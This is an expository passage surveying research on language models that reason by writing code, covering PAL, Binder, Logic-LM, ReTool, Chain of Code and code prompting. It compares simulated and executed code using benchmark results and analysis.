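A model can write many programs for the same question and take the most common result as its answer. When Gao and colleagues had the model write 40 programs per question, choosing tokens with some randomness, PAL's score on GSM8K rose from 72.0% to 80.4%. Forty chains of thought from the same model reached 78.0%, so voting cut PAL's advantage over chain-of-thought prompting from 6.4 points to 2.4. Voting filters out many of the arithmetic errors that an interpreter prevents, because chains with errors usually reach different wrong answers while correct chains agree.

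Voting helps much less when the calculation is too hard for most of the chains. In Chen and colleagues' tests on FinQA, a vote among 40 chains of thought raised the score only from 40.4% to 44.4%, while a single program scored 64.5%.

### Database queries with a model inside

Python is a poor fit for some questions, and researchers soon had models write in other languages. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Binding Language Models in Symbolic Languages*, used SQL, the standard language for querying tables. Their method, Binder, deals with questions that a query alone cannot answer. Suppose a table of shirts lists the country where each was made, and someone asks for the best-selling shirt from North America with no chemicals. The table doesn't say which countries are in North America, but a language model knows. In Binder, the query can call the model:

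```sql
SELECT Shirt FROM shirts
WHERE f_col("North America?"; Made_in) = 'yes'
  AND f_col("No chemicals?"; Shirt) = 'yes'
ORDER BY Sales DESC LIMIT 1
```

Each `f_col` call sends a column and a question to Codex and returns a new column of answers. Ordinary SQL then filters and sorts the rows. The model writes the program and also answers some of the calls inside it, as in Zhang and colleagues' recursive system three years later.

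On WikiTableQuestions, a set of questions about tables, Codex scored 48.7% when it answered directly and 61.1% when it wrote plain SQL. Binder scored 64.6%, using 14 exemplars and a vote among 20 programs. About a fifth of the questions are beyond plain SQL. In a separate set of development questions, Binder scored 41.3% on questions of this kind, compared with 31.2% for SQL and 40.3% for direct answers. On the rest, Binder scored 71.8%, SQL 68.4% and direct answers 53.4%. Binder's advantage is that it does well on both kinds of question, although most of its gain over direct answers comes from SQL itself.

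### Solvers that find the steps

A Python program spells out a procedure, so the model has to know how to solve the problem. With a logic solver, it only has to describe the problem, and the solver searches for the steps. *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition* (2025) has an example with invented words, which keep a model from relying on what it knows. Every dumpus is not red, Stella is a dumpus, and the question is whether Stella is not red. The model translates the two premises into a fact and a rule:

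```text
dumpus(Stella, True)
dumpus($x, True) >> red($x, False)
```

The rule means that if `$x` is a dumpus, then `$x` is not red. The solver matches the fact to the left side of the rule, substitutes Stella for `$x`, and derives that she is not red. The other rules in the problem, about tumpuses and yumpuses, are not needed.

In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) used a different language for each kind of task. They had the model split a question into subquestions in prose, note which subquestions depend on others, and write code for each. Math problems used Python, some factual questions used the logic language Datalog, and household tasks for a robot used a planning language. For family relations, a small solver applied rules such as "the son of a daughter is a grandson".

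With code-davinci-002, Lyu and colleagues' method scored 72.3% on GSM8K, compared with 63.3% for a chain of thought. This was close to the scores of PAL and Program of Thoughts. Accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.9% on family relations but fell from 72.5% to 63.0% on StrategyQA, where the main difficulty is recalling facts. Lyu and colleagues examined cases that the chain of thought got right and their method got wrong, and found that 29% of the errors were mistakes in Datalog syntax. They suspect that Codex had seen little Datalog in training.

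*Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to logic by having the model translate each puzzle into one of four formal notations, each with its own solver. For example, in a puzzle about five books on a shelf, the model gives each book a position from 1 to 5 and writes `blue_book > yellow_book` if the blue book is to the right of the yellow one. The solver then tries positions until every condition holds. If the solver can't read the translation, the system uses the model's ordinary chain of thought instead.

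These are the results with GPT-4, in percent:

| Test | Chain-of-thought prompting | Logic-LM | Translations the solver could run |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA (invented words, as above) | 98.8 | 83.2 | 100.0 |
| ProofWriter (deduction from rules) | 68.1 | 79.7 | 99.0 |
| FOLIO (logic problems written by experts) | 70.6 | 78.9 | 79.9 |
| LogicalDeduction (ordering objects) | 75.3 | 87.6 | 100.0 |
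| AR-LSAT (law school admission test) | 35.1 | 43.0 | 32.6 |

Pan and colleagues report an average relative gain of 10.44% over chains of thought, or about 5 percentage points. They suggest that solvers help most when a problem requires testing assumptions or eliminating options. GPT-4 did far better without a solver on PrOntoQA, which requires only steps forward from known facts, and a chain of thought follows these naturally.

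### What running the program guarantees

Lyu and colleagues wanted the steps in a chain of thought to produce the answer. In one of their examples of an ordinary chain, John sells Lego sets to buy video games, and the question is how many sets he has left. In the last step, the model calculates that he must have had 200 dollars, but it then answers 0, a number that appears nowhere in the steps. This mismatch cannot happen when an interpreter computes the answer from a program, so a reader who checks the program is checking what determined the answer.

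The guarantee begins only once the program exists. If $E(z\mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes program $z$ for question $x$, and $y^*$ is the correct answer, then

$$P(\text{correct}\mid x)=\sum_z E(z\mid x)\,\mathbf{1}[\mathrm{run}(z)=y^*]$$

The last factor is 1 if running $z$ gives $y^*$ and 0 if it does not. Every wrong answer therefore comes from a program that either does not run or does not fit the question. Accuracy still depends heavily on the executor. When Gao and colleagues had the model work out each program's output itself, accuracy on GSM8K fell to 23.2%. In Tong and colleagues' tests on 40 algorithmic tasks, running code scored 31.6 points higher than reasoning in prose.

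Logic-LM's results on PrOntoQA show the limit most clearly. The solver could run every one of GPT-4's translations, yet about one answer in six was wrong. Since the solver followed the rules it received, the errors almost certainly came from the translations. In another problem, GPT-4 confused "below" with "above" and wrote the condition `Dan > Eve` the wrong way round.

Chen and colleagues examined 198 failures of Program of Thoughts on the numerical questions in TATQA. In 47% the program had the right formula but took a wrong value from the table or text, in 33% the values were right but the formula was wrong, and in 15% both were wrong. The remaining 5% were correct answers that had been counted as failures.

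Error messages help only with programs that fail to run. Pan and colleagues sent the solver's error messages back to GPT-4 so that it could revise its translations. On AR-LSAT, the share of translations that ran rose from 32.6% to 39.8%, but accuracy among those that ran fell from 60.0% to 58.8%. *SymbolLKG* (2026) uses the same kind of loop with Microsoft's Z3 solver and describes the result as a rigorous formal proof. That is true of the reasoning from the translated problem, but the loop doesn't check the translation against the original. *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) allows for such mistakes by relaxing the logical conditions when strict solving fails to give a unique answer.

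A faulty program can also reach the right answer. Lyu and colleagues paid people to check the reasoning behind correct answers, and they judged only 66.7% of the StrategyQA reasoning fully correct. One question was whether Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success. The model's answer was correct, but its steps included the false claim that Pakistan consists of Pakistan, Afghanistan and India, which the solver used.

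### Training models to run code while they reason

PAL's model writes its whole program without seeing any results. Gao and colleagues kept to a single run for simplicity, but noted that a script could instead run the program piece by piece and give each result back to the model. Later methods trained models to work this way. *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (2025) credits the ToRA method with pioneering the approach for mathematics. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey by Hu, Zhong and colleagues, reports that work on tools in general moved from prompting to fine-tuning on examples around 2023, and then to reinforcement learning from 2024.

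Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ReTool*, trained models at the Chinese company ByteDance to reason in prose and code together. The model starts in prose and puts any code between two markers. When it writes the closing marker, generation pauses, and a script runs the code in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the rest of the computer. The output goes into the text, and the model continues from there. If the code fails, the model receives the error message and can try again. A finished trace has the form

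$$t_1\oplus c_1\oplus f_1\oplus t_2\oplus c_2\oplus f_2\oplus\dots\oplus o$$

where each $t$ is prose, each $c$ is code, each $f$ is the interpreter's feedback, $o$ is the final answer, and $\oplus$ joins the pieces.

In the first stage of training, the researchers collected written solutions to math problems and used an automatic procedure to replace manual calculations with code and its output. They then fine-tuned the model on the solutions that still reached the right answer. The second stage used reinforcement learning. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct, not on whether the code ran, so the model had to discover when code was useful. Training also excluded the interpreter's output, because the model had not written it.

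Their main test was the AIME, a hard American high school competition with 30 questions a year. All four rows below start from the same model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and give the average percentage of questions solved over 32 attempts at the test:

| Version of the model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 26.7 | not reported |
| Reinforcement learning on prose only | 40.0 | 36.7 |
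| Fine-tuning on solutions with code, and an interpreter | 40.9 | 34.5 |
| ReTool (fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning with an interpreter) | 67.0 | 49.3 |

The large gain came when the model practiced with the interpreter and received rewards for the results. With only an interpreter and good examples, as in the third row, it did no better than the model trained on prose. The prose version is a fair control because it also began with fine-tuning on written solutions, and it trained for more than twice as many steps. On the 2025 test the gap was smaller, about four questions out of 30.

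By the end of reinforcement learning, nearly 98% of the model's responses contained code, its programs were almost five times as long as at the start, and the code tended to appear earlier in the response. The responses shrank from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000 as programs replaced longer calculations in prose. These measurements show the model using code more often, although Hu and colleagues describe ReTool as a way to reduce unnecessary calls to tools.

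Later research has looked more closely at what the code contributes. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) found that trained models use the interpreter to explore problems and test guesses as well as to calculate. A model could in principle simulate such a search in prose, but it would need an enormous number of tokens. *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) found that an interpreter lets a model solve a wider range of problems within a fixed number of attempts, but helps little with geometry. Chen and colleagues had seen the same exception in 2022.

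A model can run code without using it to reason. *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (2026) points out that a model often works out the whole answer in prose and then runs a program only to confirm it. In other cases, it describes an algorithm in prose and repeats it in code. The paper proposes THINC, which trains a model to write one short plan in prose and then reason entirely through blocks of code, each building on the output of the last. *AIR* (2026) extends the loop of writing code, running it and continuing to models that take an image along with the question.

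### Agents that act through code

In mathematics, a program only has to return an answer, but software that edits files or browses the web also needs code that changes something. The textbook by van Duijn and colleagues defines an agentic language model as a model plus a harness, the ordinary program that builds its prompts, runs its tools and returns the results. The harness repeats the cycle of reasoning, acting and observing until the task is finished. To fix a bug, for example, a model might search the files, edit one, run the tests, read the failures and edit again.

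Leading models now do much of their work by writing and running code. They may still answer in prose when they need only a single calculation, but they typically handle a long task by writing a series of programs. The recursive system of Zhang and colleagues works this way, reading its input through a Python session.

Running generated programs becomes more dangerous as the programs can do more. In 2022, Chen and colleagues worried that a generated program might delete files, so they let it import only modules on a fixed list. This restriction was practical because math questions need few tools. A coding agent has to change files to be useful, so its developers usually confine it to a sandbox and limit what it can access.

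### Proofs that a computer checks

A program that calculates can test a mathematical claim on many numbers, but it cannot test all of them. Proof languages such as Lean cover every case. The model writes a statement and a proof, and a small, trusted program checks that each step follows from the definitions and from steps it has already accepted. This Lean proof shows that the sum of any two even numbers is even:

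```lean
theorem even_sum (m n a b : Nat)
    (hm : m = 2 * a) (hn : n = 2 * b) :
    m + n = 2 * (a + b) := by
  rw [hm, hn, Nat.mul_add]
```

The first three lines state the theorem that if *m* is twice *a* and *n* is twice *b*, then *m* + *n* is twice *a* + *b*. The last line proves it by replacing *m* with 2*a* and *n* with 2*b*, then expanding 2(*a* + *b*) into 2*a* + 2*b*, which makes the two sides identical. If any replacement did not match, Lean would reject the proof.

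In Logic-LM the solver finds the steps, but in Lean the model usually has to find most of them, and the computer mainly checks them. Lean suits reinforcement learning because the checker can score a proof without a person reading it. Google DeepMind trained its system AlphaProof this way, and announced in July 2024 that the system had solved three of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Models have since written Lean proofs of research results too.

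Even Lean cannot check whether a theorem means what its author intended, and a wrong translation of a problem can still have a valid proof. Pan and colleagues noted in 2023 that models could already translate a considerable fraction of mathematical problems into formal languages. For the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, people translated the problems into Lean by hand before AlphaProof began.

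## Does code help as a form of reasoning when nothing runs it?

The gains of PAL and Program of Thoughts over chains of thought could come from writing code or from having Python run it. Even a model with an interpreter may not take its answer from the program. *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* checked several tool-using models and found that, for some, a large share of final answers never appeared in the output of their programs, so the models had reached those answers in prose.

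With in-model simulation, the model writes a program but has to work out the output itself. Simulation should beat a chain of thought from the same model if code is a better form of reasoning than prose, and score about the same if only the interpreter helps.

### Three routes to an answer

Tong and colleagues compared three routes:

- **Prose:** the model reasons in ordinary language, and the prompt forbids code.
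- **Simulated code:** the model writes a Python program, simulates it in prose and gives the answer, all in one run.
- **Executed code:** a script takes the same program from the simulated route and runs it in Python.

Only the trace differs between prose and simulated code, and only the executor differs between simulated and executed code. The 40 tasks included arithmetic, sorting, string matching, graph problems and optimization, all with answers that a computer can check. Six models attempted 1,113 problems three times by each route. These are the percentages they solved:

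| Model | Prose | Simulated code | Executed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.3 | 23.6 | 47.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.7 | 20.5 | 50.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.5 | 18.1 | 51.8 |
| Codestral | 15.0 | 15.8 | 52.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.1 | 12.9 | 49.1 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 12.7 | 13.2 | 42.1 |
| All six | 17.21 | 17.37 | 48.84 |

Simulated code scored 0.15 points higher than prose on average, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.30 to +0.61. It scored lower than prose for two models and higher for four, and the difference was never larger than 1.2 points. Executed code scored 31.47 points higher than simulated code. On these tasks, writing the reasoning as a program did not clearly help unless Python ran the program.

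### How simulation loses to Python

Simulated and executed code start from the same program, so a short formula can account for the gap between them. Let $C$ be the event that the program is correct, meaning that running it gives the right answer. Let $e_C$ be the share of correct programs that the model simulates wrongly, and $r$ the share of incorrect programs for which the model still reaches the right answer. Executed code fails whenever the program is incorrect, so its error rate is $\Pr(\neg C)$. Simulated code fails on a correct program with probability $e_C$ and on an incorrect one with probability $1-r$, so its error rate is $\Pr(C)\,e_C+\Pr(\neg C)(1-r)$. Subtracting one error rate from the other gives

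$$R_{\text{sim}}-R_{\text{exec}}=\Pr(C)\,e_C-\Pr(\neg C)\,r$$

The first term on the right is what simulation loses by making mistakes that Python would not make, and the second is what it regains by reaching the right answer despite a bad program. Tong and colleagues measured them at 33.08% and 1.61%, which gives the 31.47-point gap.

The models simulated about two-thirds of their correct programs wrongly, since 48.84% of all the programs were correct and simulating them wrongly lost 33.08 points. They reached the right answer for only about 3% of the incorrect programs. That 3% is an upper limit on how often a model notices and repairs a flaw, because a model may also ignore its program and answer from the question, or follow a program that Python could not run. About 70% of the failed programs did run but returned a wrong answer, and the rest had syntax errors, crashed or ran out of time.

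### What the average hides

Tong and colleagues also grouped the tasks by how the running time of a standard algorithm grows with the size of the input, $n$. The groups behaved very differently:

| Group | Tasks | Problems | Prose | Simulated code | Executed code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant time (arithmetic) | 3 | 180 | 46.2 | 47.3 | 86.2 |
| $\log n$ (binary search) | 1 | 35 | 22.4 | 28.6 | 32.9 |
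| $n$ | 4 | 135 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| $n^2$ | 16 | 297 | 10.3 | 10.5 | 38.9 |
| NP-hard (no known fast algorithm) | 6 | 360 | 17.6 | 16.8 | 69.7 |
| $n\log n$, $n^2\log n$ and $n^3$ | 10 | 106 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

No model solved any problem in the last row by any route. Some of those problems involve sorting, which is very easy to program in Python, so the zeros probably come from how the test poses or marks the problems. The row doesn't help compare the routes, and leaving it out would raise the score for executed code to about 54% and the scores for the other two routes to about 19%, which doesn't change the conclusion.

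The NP-hard tasks matter more, because they account for over half of the gap between simulated and executed code. Python had optimization libraries available, including SciPy and PuLP, which let a model state a problem in a few lines and leave the search to the library. A model that simulates the same program has to do the search itself, without the program spelling out the steps. Some of the advantage of execution on these tasks therefore comes from the libraries' algorithms, as with the logic solvers that Pan and colleagues used.

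The other limit is the choice of models, which were mostly small or old for 2026. Tong and colleagues ran smaller tests on stronger models and on models that specialize in code, using up to 350 problems. The table gives the percentage solved, with the counts behind it:

| Model | Prose | Simulated code | Executed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 42.57 (149 of 350) | 41.43 (145 of 350) | 54.01 (175 of 324) |
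| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.73 (174 of 330) | 73.42 (116 of 158) | 77.54 (107 of 138) |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 47.71 (167 of 350) | 47.71 (167 of 350) | 55.99 (159 of 284) |
| Qwen3-Coder | 30.23 (104 of 344) | 26.86 (94 of 350) | 56.19 (168 of 299) |

Claude Opus 4.6 seems to gain 21 points from simulated code, but its three percentages are based on different numbers of answers. If the missing answers were mostly to hard problems, the scores for code are too high. If every missing answer were counted as wrong, the row would be 49.7%, 33.1% and 30.6%, with prose scoring highest. The true scores could lie anywhere between these and the reported ones, so we can't conclude from this row that code helps as a form of reasoning.

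Across all 350 problems, GPT-5.4 solved four fewer with simulated code than with prose. The two coding models also gained nothing from simulating code, although they had trained heavily on code. When missing answers are counted as wrong, executed code still leads for GPT-5.4, at 50.0%, but it falls below prose for Grok Code Fast 1, at 45.4%. The benefit of an interpreter is therefore less certain for strong models than the main test suggests.

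### Does prose contain anything that code leaves out?

Tong and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect that code is no worse than prose as a trace. They divide each trace into a core $B$, which determines the answer, and surface variation $U$, which doesn't. For a problem that fills in a table of subproblems, the core includes the rule for computing each entry, and the variation includes variable names and phrasing. They assume that prose has all the variation of code plus some more. For a linear predictor with weights $a$ on the core and $v$ on the variation, the expected squared error is

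$$R_{\text{core}}(a)+v^{\top}\Sigma_U v$$

where $\Sigma_U$ measures how much the surface varies. The first term is the same for both kinds of trace. The second is at least as large for prose, so code can never do worse.

Some evidence supports the assumption that code varies less than prose. When Gao and colleagues compared 20 pairs of solutions about objects in a row, the chains of thought described the right-most object as the fifth item, the third item or the last item, depending on the question, while the programs consistently wrote `objects[-1]`. But the proof also assumes that the extra wording of prose carries no information about the answer, which is most of what it is meant to show. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions may fail if prose carries a useful signal or code omits something.

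Researchers tested the idea on real models by translating programs into prose. A model then answered each question from the question alone, with its own chain of thought, or with the translated program. They found no significant difference between the chains of thought and the translated programs across the models they tried.

A more detailed test with Claude Haiku 4.5 was less favorable to code, with native prose ahead at every setting. The model solved 32.7% of the problems from the question alone, 55.7% with its native prose, and between 42.4% and 50.0% with translated programs, depending on how many examples the translator had seen. In the main run, with ten examples, the model solved 56.5% with native prose and 52.0% with translated programs.

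The gap was 13.3 points with no examples and 4.5 with ten, so poor translation explains part of it. The rest could also come from the translator, or from something in the prose that the programs lacked. The result still weakens the claim that a program contains everything useful in a chain of thought.

### Simulation needs written values

Without an interpreter, PAL scored 23.2% on GSM8K, only 3.5 points above standard prompting. In that test, Gao and colleagues' exemplars contained a program followed immediately by the final answer, in a line such as `ans = 9`.

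In this ablation, which is often taken as a test of simulation, the model never wrote down the value of any variable. It had to work out the whole program's result in the few tokens of the answer, which a chain of thought is meant to avoid. Sprague and colleagues later found the same weakness in models that wrote a plan and then answered immediately.

*Chain of Code* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2023) tested two ways for a model to simulate its own program. In one, the model read the program and gave only the answer. In the other, it also wrote out the program's state (the current value of each variable) as it went along, as in Nye and colleagues' scratchpad. On GSM8K, the answer-only version scored 22%, close to the 23.2% that Gao and colleagues reported for PAL without Python, and writing out the state raised this to 45%. An ordinary chain of thought scored 63%, and running the code scored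 71%. Gao and colleagues' figure therefore understates what simulation can do, though even simulation with the state written out scored well below prose with the models of the time.

### Chain of Code

Li and colleagues designed Chain of Code for questions that mix calculation with judgments that Python cannot make. To count the fruit in a list, the model might write:

```python
items = {"apple": 1, "violin": 1, "plum": 3}
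count = 0
for item in items:
    if is_fruit(item):
        count += items[item]
```

Python has no `is_fruit` function, so the line that calls it fails. Chain of Code then gives the model the question, the program so far and the current state, and prompts it to predict the next state. Python resumes at the next line it can run. Binder also calls a model from within a program, but its queries mark the calls explicitly, whereas Chain of Code calls the model whenever Python reports an error.

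The main test was BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks on which earlier language models had done poorly. Some are algorithmic, such as sorting words, and others concern language, such as spotting sarcasm. Using OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and three exemplars per task, Li and colleagues obtained these average scores:

| Method | All tasks | Algorithmic tasks | Language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 55 | 41 | 67 |
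| Chain of thought | 72 | 71 | 74 |
| Chain of Code | 84 | 95 | 74 |
| Python only | 48 | 80 | 18 |
| Simulation, writing the state | 63 | 58 | 68 |
| Simulation, answer only | 57 | 50 | 63 |

Chain of Code scored 84% overall, against 72% for chains of thought. All of the gain came from the algorithmic tasks, where Python ran most of the code. On the language tasks, the two methods tied. Without Python, the same programs did worse than chains of thought on both kinds of task. These results are good evidence for combining a model with an interpreter, but they are evidence against code as a form of reasoning on its own.

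Simulation worked on two tasks that are easy if the model records each change. One requires tracking objects as people swap them, and the other requires working out whether the last person in a chain of statements about who lies is telling the truth. Simulation scored 71% and 96% on them when the model wrote out the state, but 24% and 50%, about the same as guessing, when it gave only an answer.

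When nothing runs the code, a short program can help a model less than a longer chain of thought. On multi-step arithmetic, models that simulated the program scored 0% even when they wrote out its state, while chains of thought scored 48% and running the program in Python scored 100%. This is probably because a program can put a long expression on one line. Python can evaluate that line directly, but the state after it is just the final answer, so a model simulating the program writes no intermediate results. The pattern was similar for closing a sequence of brackets, where simulation scored 1%, chains of thought 50% and Python 99%.

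Simulation with the state beat chains of thought on 7 of the 23 tasks. The largest gain, from 60% to 93%, was on a task about when a person could have visited a place, given their movements during the day. On logical puzzles about the order of objects, it scored 79% against 66%. These questions need little arithmetic, and a program gives the facts a clear structure.

The gap between prose and simulated code was smaller in stronger models. In a test without exemplars, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 56% with chains of thought and 45% with simulated code. GPT-4 scored 78% and 75%, and reached 82% when Python ran its programs. The newer models that Tong and colleagues tested scored the same with simulated code as with prose. The tests differ too much to establish a trend, but they suggest that older models were worse at following their own programs than at reasoning in words.

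### Code as a way to restate a question

In code prompting, the program never computes an answer at all. Puerto, Tutek and colleagues (2024), in *Code Prompting Elicits Conditional Reasoning Abilities in Text+Code LLMs*, used it on questions about rules, such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit. One prompt has the model rewrite the question and the rules as code, with the original text kept in comments. A second prompt gives the model this code and asks for a chain of thought and an answer, both in prose. For a widow asking about a benefit, the code might be:

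```python
# You can claim if your partner has died and you are under 66.
partner_has_died = True
under_66 = None
can_claim = None
if partner_has_died and under_66:
    can_claim = True
```

`None` marks what the model doesn't know, here the person's age. Nothing runs the code, and nobody asks the model to simulate it.

Puerto and colleagues compared this with giving the model the original text, also followed by a chain of thought. They used three sets of questions. ConditionalQA is about government policies, ShARC is about rules in ordinary language, and BoardgameQA has artificial rules that can conflict. BoardgameQA comes in three versions that need one, two or three steps. The scores are F1 scores, which combine how many of a model's answers are right with how many of the right answers it finds. Each cell gives the score with text and then with code:

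| Test | GPT-3.5 | Mixtral 8x7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConditionalQA | 58.7 → 60.6 | 48.2 → 44.7 | 35.7 → 33.3 |
| ShARC | 63.0 → 55.0 | 53.8 → 59.1 | 43.6 → 49.9 |
| BoardgameQA, one step | 51.2 → 58.7 | 56.4 → 53.3 | 47.4 → 53.8 |
| BoardgameQA, two steps | 37.4 → 55.6 | 39.6 → 47.4 | 48.8 → 51.3 |
| BoardgameQA, three steps | 27.8 → 50.3 | 30.2 → 44.7 | 47.9 → 48.8 |

Code scored an average of 8.5 points higher in 11 of the 15 comparisons and 4.2 points lower in the other four. The largest gains were on the BoardgameQA questions with the most steps.

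Puerto and colleagues attribute the gain to the syntax of code, partly because GPT-3.5 did worse when they translated the code back into plain language. But on the development questions for BoardgameQA, most of the gain remained after back-translation. Code had beaten the original text by about 15, 22 and 16 points for one, two and three steps, and back-translation lost only 1.4, 5.4 and 3.7 of those points. This suggests that restating the rules clearly mattered more than the syntax. ConditionalQA was an exception, since back-translation did worse there than the original text. They ran each ablation only once, and scores with the original text varied by 10 points or more between runs on the harder BoardgameQA questions, so these proportions are imprecise.

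Scores on BoardgameQA fell by 7 to 10 points when the code was replaced with random, irrelevant code. About half of the gain from using code remained, and that half cannot have come from the logic in the code. Part of it may have come from the model giving a definite answer more often. GPT-3.5 and Mixtral too often replied "not enough information" to the original text, whereas the code prompt named the variable that held the answer and included an instruction to keep track of it.

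Their other explanation is that code helps a model keep track of facts. They stopped GPT-3.5 after each line of its reasoning and asked it about the facts in the question. Among questions that it went on to answer correctly, it got these facts wrong 39% to 71% of the time with text prompts and 4% to 15% of the time with code prompts.

The gap is large, but the two conditions used different checks. The model had to judge whether a statement was true after text, but give the value of a variable after code. On ConditionalQA, the model with text prompts made more errors on the check for questions it answered correctly than for those it got wrong, so the check does not seem to measure what the model needed to answer.

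Code prompts had the largest advantage over text prompts when the prompt had one exemplar for each possible answer. The advantage shrank with two or three exemplars per answer, but code prompts with one still did better than text prompts with three.

### One program for a whole task

Chae and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models as Compilers*, tested a method called Think-and-Execute. A model studies examples of a task and writes pseudocode, a program-like outline that need not be valid Python, for solving any question of that type. For each new question, the model then simulates the pseudocode, writing out intermediate results. On seven algorithmic tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, this method did better than both ordinary chains of thought and programs that the model wrote separately for each question. The models also did better with pseudocode than with a plain-language plan for the same task.

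With Think-and-Execute, a model finds a procedure once and reuses it, whereas with chain-of-thought prompting it has to find one from scratch for every question. Some of the gain over chain of thought must come from this reuse rather than the program-like notation. The comparison with plans in plain language is fairer, and it is the best evidence here that program-like notation can help when no interpreter runs it.

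### Why the studies disagree

The studies that found gains used code for different purposes from Tong and colleagues, whose models had to invent a program for each problem and then carry out every operation in it. Many of the problems involved long calculations, where a single mistake makes the answer wrong, and without Python the models got only about one in six right with either method. A clearer trace is unlikely to help if the model then loses track of the calculation.

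Puerto and colleagues' questions required almost no calculation. They were hard because the model had to find which rules applied and remember which conditions held, and code sets out the rules and conditions one by one. In Think-and-Execute, the model already had a suitable procedure when it reached a question. The gains Li and colleagues saw from simulation were on similar tasks, where the order of events or objects mattered more than arithmetic.

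The studies also tested different models. The gains from code prompts come from 2023 models, and the prompts gave them a structure that newer models may supply on their own. Puerto and colleagues also cite earlier work in which code prompts beat text on a Codex model but had mixed results on text-davinci-002. None of the positive studies includes a model as strong as GPT-5.4, which gained nothing from simulated code on Tong and colleagues' tasks, though that result doesn't rule out a benefit on questions about rules.

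### Words inside the code

The form of a program can also matter when Python runs it. In earlier work, adding a calculator to Codex's chains of thought raised its GSM8K score by 2.3 points, while PAL's gain over chains of thought was 6.4 points. The comparison is rough because the baselines came from different prompts, but correct arithmetic explains less than half of PAL's gain. The rest probably came from the programs setting up problems correctly more often than the chains did.

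Meaningful names seem to be important to this. When Gao and colleagues used single-letter variable names, PAL's accuracy on GSM8K fell below that of chain-of-thought prompting. Python still ran the programs in the same way, so the loss must have come from the programs the model wrote. Random names had the same effect on questions about dates and colored objects. Removing only the comments lowered accuracy little on those questions.

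Puerto and colleagues found something similar with code that is never run. Replacing variable and function names with anonymous ones lowered GPT-3.5's score on BoardgameQA by 4 to 7 points, and removing the original text from the comments lowered it by 5 to 17. In both studies, the structure of code helped most when ordinary words connected it to the question.

A model also needs enough training on code for PAL to help. The early model text-davinci-001 solved 26.5% of GSM8K problems with chains of thought and only 8.6% with PAL, even though an interpreter ran the code. Its successor text-davinci-002, which OpenAI built from a code model, solved 46.9% with chains of thought and 65.8% with PAL.

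### Where prose does better

Some questions are hard to put into a program. One BIG-Bench Hard task is to pick the funny change to a famous name. Text-davinci-003 scored 76% on it when answering directly, 70% with chains of thought and 55% with Chain of Code, even though Chain of Code let the model judge the humor itself.

*Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* (Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues, 2026) compares prose and programs on visual puzzles that the computer scientist Mikhail Bongard published in 1970. Each puzzle has six images that follow a rule and six that break it or follow a different one. For example, one group may show elongated shapes and the other compact ones. The researchers gave a model the rule and five images from each group, and asked it to sort the remaining two.

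In the prose condition, the model examined the images and reasoned step by step. In the program condition, it wrote Python functions to classify an image, and Python ran them. The functions could have adjustable settings, such as how round a shape must be to count as compact, and a search procedure chose the values that best fitted the example images. These are the percentages that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sorted correctly:

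| Type of rule | Prose | Programs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 90.4 | 85.8 | 91.9 |
| Numbers | 87.8 | 75.6 | 83.3 |
| Similarity | 84.5 | 89.3 | 89.3 |
| Size | 97.2 | 93.1 | 95.8 |
| Spatial relations | 74.4 | 79.2 | 81.5 |
| All | 83.5 | 82.1 | 86.5 |

Prose did better on rules that depended on general concepts, and programs did better on spatial relations and similarity, which can be measured. Langenfeld and colleagues conclude that programs suit exact calculation. Yet prose also did better on rules about numbers, because these puzzles often require the model to decide what counts as a part before counting. A program can only count what it has a definition for, and each image may need to be divided into parts differently.

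The combined system used a program when it fitted at least 90% of the example images, and prose otherwise. It did best overall, but worse than prose alone on numbers and size. In a harder version of the test, where the model had to find the rule itself, the combined system raised Claude's total from 44 puzzles to 51, compared with an average of 47 for people.

Whether prose or programs work better also depends on how well a model writes code. GPT-4o sorted 77.5% of the images correctly with prose and 72.7% with programs, and prose gave better results for every type of rule, including spatial relations.

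## Why did researchers come to credit code training for step-by-step reasoning?

Writing reasoning steps as code does little for a model that also has to work out what the code does. Training on code could still help, because a model that has read millions of programs might learn to reason in steps and then do so in ordinary prose. *How does GPT Obtain its Ability?*, a long blog post that Fu, Peng and Khot published in December 2022 about the origins of ChatGPT's abilities, makes the best-known case for this idea. OpenAI had disclosed little about how it trained its models, so they pieced the history together from its papers, its documentation and the models' behavior.

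### The argument from OpenAI's models

The original GPT-3 of 2020 was trained on about 300 billion tokens of web pages, books and Wikipedia. Fu and colleagues wrote that it could not use chains of thought, but that two 2022 models, code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-002, could. They gave no scores for GPT-3, but Wang and colleagues likewise found in a preliminary test that chain-of-thought prompting helped it little.

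Fu and colleagues saw two main differences between the old model and the new ones. OpenAI had trained the new ones on code and fine-tuned them to follow instructions. It had also tuned an intermediate model, text-davinci-001, on instructions but presumably had not trained it much on code, and that model was poor at chain-of-thought reasoning. This suggested to Fu and colleagues that instruction tuning was not enough, so they called code the "number one suspect".

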